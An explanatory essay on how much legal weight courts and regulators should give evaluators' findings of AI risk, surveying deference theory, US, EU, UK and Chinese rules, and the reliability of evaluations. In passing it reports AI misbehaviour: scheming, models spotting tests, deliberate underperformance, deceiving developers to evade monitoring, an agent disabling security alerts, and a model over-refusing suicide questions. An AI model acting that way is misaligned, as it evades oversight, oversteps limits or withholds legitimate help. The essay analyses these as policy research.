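# How far courts and regulators should defer to evaluators' findings of AI risk

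## What is an evaluator's finding, and what does it mean to defer to it?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers, independent organisations and government institutes run evaluations on the most capable models before release. A finding is the conclusion an evaluator draws from a test. Findings matter in law when regulators, judges and juries decide whether a model goes on the market and who pays if it does damage. These decision-makers can seldom run the tests themselves, or even follow them closely, so they have to rely to some extent on the evaluator's judgement. Deference means giving another body's judgement weight because of who made it, beyond the weight its reasons deserve. A judge who works through the test records and is persuaded by them is therefore not deferring to the evaluator.

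### Who tests what

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try hard to bring out its full ability, an effort called elicitation. It might test whether the model can write code that breaks into a server or walk a novice through making a pathogen. A behaviour evaluation looks at what the model tends to do, whether or not anyone asks for it. For example, Apollo Research, an independent laboratory, tests for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. In a safeguard evaluation, testers attack the protections around the model, for instance by rewording forbidden requests or wearing down its refusals over a long conversation.

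The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a description of current practice by an association of leading AI developers, places safeguard tests after capability tests. The developer first checks whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. What a finding can support depends on the kind of test. A capability finding is weak evidence of what the public could get out of a model with working safeguards. A safeguard finding holds only until someone discovers a better attack, which may well happen after release.

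Developers know their own systems best and have the most to lose from bad news about them. Independent evaluators include Apollo and METR, which tests how far models can carry out AI research on their own. These evaluators usually work by arrangement with the developer, who controls what they see. Some rerun the developer's tests or review its reasoning, while others use their own methods. Government evaluators include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026). A government body may have classified knowledge about weapons or cyber operations that no company has.

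### From a test score to a courtroom

In a hypothetical test, a government institute gives a new model ten simulated company networks to attack, with a fixed amount of computing time and no human help. The model takes full control of six, and the institute concludes that the model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. This is a positive finding, meaning a finding that a danger is present. If the model had failed on all ten, the institute would have had a null finding, meaning that it did not find the danger it was testing for. A null finding is weaker than showing that no danger exists.

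A result of "six out of ten" does not by itself show that a model "can carry out a serious cyberattack". For example, nobody may have been defending the simulated networks. The Frontier Model Forum wants outside reviewers to probe this sort of gap between a result and a claim. Its own example, which is close to the invented one, is whether "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden token, measure real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles.

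A regulator then takes the finding and asks how many people would use the model to attack something if it were released, and how often they would succeed. It decides the answer is bad enough and bars the release. The developer sues, and a judge who has never seen a network intrusion must decide whether the regulator's decision stands. Or the regulator allows the release, a hospital loses its records in an attack that used the model, and the hospital's lawyers produce the finding to show that the developer had warning. By then the finding is one sentence in a thick file, and "the experts found it dangerous" covers four different questions, only some of which are within the institute's expertise.

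### Fact, prediction, law and value

What the test showed is a question of fact, and evaluators know more about it than anyone else involved. They can say whether the six takeovers were flukes, whether the task descriptions gave too much away, and how much a different prompt would change the score. They can still be wrong. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often tell tests apart from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape notice. But a judge with no training in the field is unlikely to correct such mistakes by instinct.

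Evaluators can supply part of a prediction about what will happen after a model's release. They can estimate how long its safeguards would hold against a skilled attacker. They have no special knowledge of how many criminals would try to use it, how quickly hospitals patch their systems, or whether attackers already get the same help from a rival's model. Police, insurers and network defenders know more about these questions.

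Suppose also that the statute lets the regulator block a model that poses "an unreasonable risk of serious harm to critical infrastructure". Whether a mid-sized company's network counts as critical infrastructure is a matter of legal interpretation. The finding takes the word "serious" from a testing protocol, where it may not mean the same thing as in the statute.

Whether the risk is acceptable is a question of value. Even if everyone agreed that release would cause one extra hospital shutdown a year and also help defenders repair thousands of software flaws, further testing could not settle whether the regulator should accept that trade. An evaluator may have a view on this, but as a citizen rather than as an expert. Bengio and colleagues respect this limit by making no specific policy recommendations in their assessment, to which more than 100 experts contributed. They instead describe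 an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data risks leaving society exposed. Choosing which of these risks to take is also a question of value.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had to decide how much risk to accept without knowing whether the models would give that help. Under the practice that the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer makes this decision itself, so the decision furthest from testers' expertise is left to the party that profits from release.

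However, an evaluator's findings of fact depend partly on its values. Somebody at the institute had to decide that six networks out of ten was enough to justify the word "can". If the bar had been nine, the same score would have produced a null finding. Lowering the bar causes more false alarms but misses fewer dangers, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile is a value judgment. A court that defers on the facts therefore also adopts some of the evaluator's values, unless the evaluator publishes the raw score and its reasons for setting the bar where it did.

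### Four degrees of legal weight

A legislature that wants officials to take findings seriously can choose how seriously. The examples below continue the invented case.

| Degree | What the decision-maker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Ignore the finding | The regulator approves release and never mentions the institute's finding. |
| Must-answer | Disagree, but only with reasons | The regulator approves release and explains in writing why it thinks the simulated networks were too easy. |
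| Presumptive | Depart from the finding only if someone rebuts it | The ban stays until the developer shows that the model fails against defended networks. |
| Binding | Nothing except apply it | The institute files its finding and the ban follows automatically. |

The change from a must-answer rule to a presumptive one probably makes the largest practical difference, because it shifts the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A regulator who ends up unsure can still approve the model under a must-answer rule, but must keep it off the market under a presumptive one.

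A binding finding need not leave all four questions to the institute, which has no expertise on two of them. If the legislature has already decided that no model able to take over a defended network may be sold, it has settled the questions of law and value, and the institute decides only the question of fact. A finding can also carry different weight on different questions. For example, it could be presumptive about what the test showed but only advisory about whether to release the model.

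### Weighing an expert's view, or adopting it

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. He answered that people should normally accept an authority when following its directives will lead them to act better, by the reasons that already apply to them, than working things out for themselves. For Raz, following a directive means letting it replace one's other reasons rather than weighing it alongside them, and he calls such a reason pre-emptive. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, quotes Raz extending the idea to experts: people who do not let expert advice pre-empt their own assessment of the evidence get no benefit from it.

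The argument for this rests on error rates. A judge who gets technical questions wrong more often than the institute does could form her own view first and then give the institute's finding some extra weight. When that weight brings her round to the institute's view, she errs at its rate, but when she still disagrees, she errs at her own, higher rate. She does as well as the institute only if she sets her own view aside entirely.

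Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects the argument that an expert's judgement should replace one's own, and discusses an experiment that its defenders cite. A light flashes green 75 per cent of the time, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats pick green every time and are right in 75 per cent of cases. People spread their guesses in proportion to the odds, which makes them right in only 62.5 per cent (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Lackey replies that matching the rats' score does not require replacement. A person could match it by treating the expert's view as evidence strong enough to outweigh her own every time. She could beat it by following the expert except when she knows the expert is wrong, which works only if she keeps weighing her own evidence. Replacement also gives no guidance when two authorities contradict each other. Lackey concludes that experts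 are always advisers, as they are in trials, where nobody tells jurors that an expert's testimony replaces their judgement, since that would leave jurors little to do.

This seems right for courts, because Raz's argument assumes that the person deferring has no other relevant information, and trials are designed to produce it. Lackey also imagines an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer purely on a colleague's word, without having seen the scans. The diagnosis is correct, and the oncologist may even know that it is, but Lackey thinks she is unfit to assert it as an expert because she cannot answer any questions about it. An official who gives a court only an institute's conclusion, with the evidence withheld for security reasons, is in the same position.

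Raz's idea works better as an account of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authority, such as a doctor's diagnosis, which gives a reason to believe something, from practical authority, which gives a reason to act. McMyler doubts that pre-emptive reasons for belief make sense. But a law that makes findings binding does not need them, because it requires the regulator only to act as though the model could carry out the attack, whatever the regulator privately thinks. Pre-emption can also be narrow. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a manager's order displaces an employee's opinion about efficiency but not the objection that the task is dangerous. A statute could likewise settle what the test showed and leave open whether the risk is worth running.

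### Choosing between experts

A developer may bring its own evaluator to court to testify that the model cannot do what the institute says it can. Telling the judge to weigh the evidence does not help much if she cannot understand it. In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, Brewer compares this to asking a dozen people who know no mathematics to settle a dispute among mathematicians over whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Judges and juries faced with rival scientists fall back on credentials, reputation and demeanour, and Brewer argues that choices made on that basis are "epistemically arbitrary", even when correct. He thinks this breaches a norm the law already accepts, which he calls intellectual due process. In *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, Faigman shares the worry about judges' lack of training and proposes bringing scientific peer review into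 the courts.

Goldman (2001) is less pessimistic in *Experts*. He concedes that a novice cannot check the claims inside a field, but argues that the novice may still have indirect grounds for thinking one expert better than another. He lists five: how each expert's arguments fare against the other's, how many other experts agree with each, and each expert's credentials and ratings, interests, and track record.

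Courts are well suited to watching experts argue. If the institute answers every objection and the developer's expert leaves the main ones unanswered, that is some sign that the institute knows more, though a well-coached witness can give the same impression without knowing more. Credentials help less with AI than with medicine because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, qualification and accreditation standards for evaluators are at an early stage.

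Counting heads is treacherous, and Goldman shows why with a little probability. Let H be the hypothesis that the model can carry out the attack, and let X and Y stand for two evaluators each concluding that it can. Their joint testimony should multiply the odds on H by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

If each evaluator reaches that conclusion 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false, one evaluator's finding should move a judge from even odds to 80 per cent confidence. A second evaluator, working independently, should raise her confidence to about 94 per cent. But if the second just repeats the first, the right-hand fraction equals one and she should stay at 80. The same is true whenever the second evaluator is as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when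 it is right. An outside body that reruns a developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring will catch mistakes in how the tests were run, but it will repeat any flaw in their design. Agreement between evaluators who used different methods is much stronger evidence.

On interests, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A developer testing its own model has the same incentive as a drug company to reach favourable conclusions. Independent evaluators have a weaker form of this incentive if they need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model. A government institute answers to ministers, who may want to attract investment or to look tough.

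Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get about experts. Someone without training can't check in advance a prediction that an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it was right. Evaluators' findings can be checked this way mainly when a null finding clears a model for release, because the public soon discovers what the testers missed. When a positive finding stops a release, nobody sees what the model would have done unless a comparable one is released elsewhere. The visible record will therefore include evaluators' misses but leave out most of their false alarms.

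## What legal force do evaluators' findings have now?

No rule written for advanced AI models in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union keeps a model off the market solely because an evaluator has found it dangerous. Most findings are advisory. They have the most force in the EU, where officials can order a model withdrawn in response to a finding but don't have to. China requires companies to pass an assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, though the assessment mostly concerns the chatbot's output.

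| Regime | Who makes the finding | Weight on release | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | National Security Agency, with other agencies | Advisory | Since June 2026 |
| US testing agreements | CAISI (now CAISSI) | Advisory | Since the Biden administration |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Mostly the developer | Advisory, unless the developer's own published rules promise more | California since January 2026; the others from January 2027 |
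| EU AI Act | AI Office, or experts appointed for it | Advisory, but can open the way to an order | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| UK testing arrangements | AISI | Advisory | No statute |
| China's filing rules | The company or an outside assessor | Close to binding for public chatbots | Since August 2023 |

### The American executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides this in consultation with the National Cyber Director and other officials. The order tells them to measure only cyber ability, so a model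 that could walk a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

The designation has very little legal effect. A developer may ask the government whether its model is covered, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners, who may have the model for some time before the public does. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Under the final text, the section cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and a closing clause denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court.

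The NSA's finding therefore determines a model's category but is only advisory on whether the developer can release it. If the NSA had run the hypothetical test in which a model took over six of ten company networks, it could have designated the model, but the developer could still have released it immediately without breaching the order.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies some ways a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for coverage might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and provides no new money. The government can still go beyond the order when it thinks a model is dangerous. The order leaves agencies' existing authority alone, and by early July the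 administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5, a model with advanced cyber abilities.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August, but on 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it. Some of the testing process is classified, though apparently not all. A White House spokesperson said the administration would not necessarily make even the unclassified parts public, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

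Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the organisation wants to know what the framework contains, what legal authority supports it and which companies take part. It also argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. This claim goes further than the text of the order, which lets companies refuse to take part. But the consequences of refusing may depend on the framework or on undocumented pressure.

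The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the government then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the fullest account of the refusal. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The office cited national security, a cybersecurity information-sharing statute and the privilege that protects officials' internal deliberations. The only record it listed of the scheme's legal authority was a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these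 claims as of early November.

The list of withheld records includes 28 messages to AI laboratories, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the partners cleared for early access to a covered model. So officials had evidently treated at least one model as covered and helped decide who received it first. Nobody outside the scheme can tell what happens when a model does badly in the NSA's tests. The framework might require a participating developer to answer the findings in writing, which would make it a must-answer scheme for those who join, or it might not mention findings.

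### The government's civilian testers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, works under voluntary agreements with developers. Earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for publishing the results. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and published some of its assessments. The published findings are not legally binding, but they could embarrass a developer or warn its customers.

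In June officials told the centre to stop publishing while the administration put the executive order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. The centre kept testing models internally. OpenAI argued for giving it more resources and responsibilities. White House advisers, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, worried that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment.

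The centre still had not resumed publishing by November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration dismissed one director in April within days of hiring him, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute has been acting director since. The centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), dates from when Trump was telling the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

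In October the administration also planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

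Both sides could be right, because evaluators can influence officials without having a strong claim to deference in court. Advisers close to the president may have more say over releases than a small office in the Commerce Department ever did. But a judge would have less reason to trust their findings. She would have to consider whether political superiors had shaped the conclusions, and she cannot check the centre's track record, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence a novice has, as long as the centre publishes nothing.

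The administration has meanwhile asked companies to arrange their own checks. On 29 September it signed a one-page accord with six of them, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee both. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies set deadlines to have an auditor in place by the end of the year and hold a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

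The accord is voluntary and states only that writing its commitments into law may make sense "over time". Congress has not done so, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is still reworking the main bill, the FRONTIER Act. Even if every signatory keeps its word, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working properly, and the company still decides whether to put a particular model on sale.

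### What the states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have revenue above $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

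*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind this. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies means to check their claims. This is meant to produce better evidence for later policy, which may be why SB 53 does not specify how a developer should respond to a bad result.

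A finding can still bind a developer through the developer's own promises. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. For example, a framework might commit the company to withholding any model that can take over a defended network until adequate safeguards are in place. If tests show that a model can do this and the company releases it without those safeguards, the company has broken the law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company chose the threshold, probably ran the tests, and can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A cautious company that makes firm promises also takes on more legal risk than a rival whose framework is vague.

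New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, at first went further by prohibiting developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). An evaluator's finding of risk would have been obvious evidence under that rule, though someone would still have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Hochul complained when she signed the bill that it lacked "adequate specificity", and she had already agreed with the legislature to amend it to be closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

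The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the earlier article and replaced it with one organised around transparency, incident reports and disclosure statements. It appears to have dropped the ban. It leaves out the third-party audits that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives a new office in the state's financial regulator the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Those rules might eventually require more of developers' evaluations than the statute does.

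Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It is the first US law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028. The auditor must know the field and have no financial stake in the company, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

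These audits, however, assess compliance. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text as one chamber passed it), the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially met the law's requirements and on the quality of its internal controls. A company that fully followed a weak framework could release a dangerous model and still get a clean audit. The bill's bar on release concerns paperwork. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee.

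The same text shows how cautiously legislators have treated test results. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But the definition excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to bring it out, as does California's law. The exclusion is reasonable, because developers might stop looking for deception if every test that elicited it set off a 72-hour deadline. But it also means that a finding of scheming, which Apollo Research tests for, reaches the state more slowly. The finding might appear in the summary published at release, or in the confidential summaries of risk from internal use that large developers send the state, normally every three months.

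Illinois's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These maximums are 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading laboratories. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk may matter more to those laboratories, because the attorney general has a case against a developer that publishes a reassuring summary of an alarming test, whether or not the model was actually dangerous.

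### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act gives officials powers that the American rules do not. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must test it, including by simulated attack, and reduce the risks. No authority has to approve the model before release, but the European Commission supervises providers through its AI Office.

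Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a provider that refuses. Neither CAISI nor AISI can compel a company to hand over anything.

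Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". These requests are effectively binding, because a provider that ignores one faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Oddly, the condition of serious and substantiated concern is attached to the milder measure but missing from the clause on withdrawal. A provider facing a recall would presumably argue that a harsher measure needs at least as strong a finding.

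The four degrees of weight do not describe this arrangement well. The Commission may decide not to act on an alarming finding, which makes the finding advisory. But it cannot use the mitigation power without an evaluation that raises serious concern, so a provider that wants to resist an order has good reason to attack the evaluation.

Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give its facts and reasons. The Commission may then use its investigative powers, but it doesn't have to.

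The Act's duties on providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In late 2025, the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly the separate rules on high-risk systems.

A voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, spells out what good testing involves. Its signatories agree to evaluate their models themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders do so too. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. They also agree not to go ahead with a model whose systemic risks they judge unacceptable. As in California, the company sets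 its own criteria for that judgement, but here the AI Office receives a report on the model and can run its own tests if it doubts the company's judgement. Meta refused to sign the code. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they are meeting their duties under the Act.

### Influence without powers in Britain, and filing in China

Britain's AISI has no statutory power to demand a model or delay its release. Its influence comes from the quality of its work and from developers' willingness to let it test models before launch. Events in September 2026 showed that this willingness has limits, and that some of those limits were apparently set in Washington.

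Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI released further models, and Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share them with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy had exceptions or American testers had gone first.

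If the reports are right, an American request with no known legal force was enough to keep Britain's AISI, one of the world's best-funded government evaluators, from testing a model. Britain could have passed a law entitling AISI to test any model sold in the country, as the EU has in effect done for its AI Office. Such a law might not have given AISI access before a model's American launch, but it would have given AISI a legal right to test the model once it went on sale in Britain.

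Since August 2023, China has required any company offering the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, in practice before launch. The accompanying technical standard sets pass marks, such as a chatbot refusing at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse. These assessments are closer to binding findings than anything in the American or European rules. However, much of the standard concerns political content, and it offers little guidance on how much weight to give a finding that a model can break into computer networks.

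### Developers acting on their own findings

Developers can also hold back a model because of their own findings. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would hold back its latest model for six weeks and limit its own employees' use of it (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, did not meet the standard it thinks more capable models require. Amodei wrote that without stronger protections, criminals were more likely to misuse the model, and the model was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

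The delay shows that a developer will sometimes make real sacrifices because of a test result. It is weaker evidence of how often developers find a problem and release the model anyway, since a company has little reason to announce that. Competition also limits how long any one company will wait. Amodei presented the delay partly as a way to push other developers towards a wider halt, and suggested that Anthropic would not hold back while rivals overtook it. He would like Congress to let CAISSI decide when a pause in training is warranted.

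Outside evaluators may be able to check some of this. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture into the company with "employee-like access" to its models. That is much better access than a visiting evaluator usually gets, but Anthropic can limit it or do without the evaluators, as the Associated Press notes of the big developers generally. If METR thinks in January that the classifiers are still too weak and Anthropic disagrees, Anthropic can release the model unless its published framework commits it to wait.

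## How reliable are evaluations of AI risk?

One demonstration is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failed tests can't show that it lacks one. If an evaluator records a model taking over a simulated network, and a second team repeats the attack, the developer can argue that real networks are harder to attack, but it can't deny that the attack worked. If the model fails on every simulated network in the test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly, overlooked a kind of attack or stopped too soon. A regulator who relies on a null finding also relies on the assumptions the evaluator made in ruling out the other explanations.

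Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out these assumptions before most of the laws described above took effect. In the usual procedure they describe, evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design "proxy" tasks to stand in for the harmful ones, try to get the model to do them, and, if it succeeds, trigger some action, such as withholding the model. If it fails, the developer treats it as safe to release. That inference holds only if the list of threats is complete, a model that fails the proxy task would also fail at the real one, and the testers brought out everything the model can do.

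Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. Experts can work out much of what criminals would try, and testers can give themselves advantages that the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart did not see how anyone could justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own, which might find a way to cause harm that no human had considered, or underperform on purpose. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act on them.

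This was an argument rather than an experiment, but later evidence bears on it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. This is unlikely to have been on anyone's list of threats. As for warning signs, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, nearly four months later. Researchers have learned more about the other two assumptions, on proxy tasks and on bringing out a model's full ability.

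### Does the test measure the danger?

A test has construct validity when it measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. This was often true of alignment benchmarks, which test for qualities such as "harmlessness". Of all 445, fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter relied at least partly on material that was easy to obtain. For example, a benchmark might reuse questions from an exam that bans calculators. Such exams use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

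These benchmarks came from academic conferences up to 2024, and the private tests that government institutes run may well be better. But a benchmark can measure the wrong thing even when its designers have thought about safety. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail anyone who needed help.

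The most thorough check of a proxy for biological risk is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Leading models outperform experts on written biology benchmarks, and the trial tested whether this ability would help beginners at a laboratory bench. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to work with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without misuse classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI models.

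For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
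| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no detectable difference on the main outcome. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. A regulator who inferred from the benchmarks that these models would give novices the skills of virologists would have been wrong about most novices, at least over eight weeks.

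A regulator would also be wrong to take the trial as proof of safety. Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, again with wide uncertainty. A real attacker could also take longer than the trial's eight weeks, or find a collaborator.

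The models are also more than a year old. In a reply that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says Anthropic has since seen "concerning results" in its own trials of biological assistance. The reply gives no figures, so those trials are hard to compare with this one.

Studies done on a screen cost less to run. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer computer-based tasks, typically one each. But a study like this can't test practical skills such as pipetting, and Hong and colleagues' results suggest that the benchmarks mislead most about these skills.

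Similar doubts apply to software. METR estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a human would need. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares these estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. On OpenAI's work, the length of task that models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Naam attributes this to test designers favouring tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

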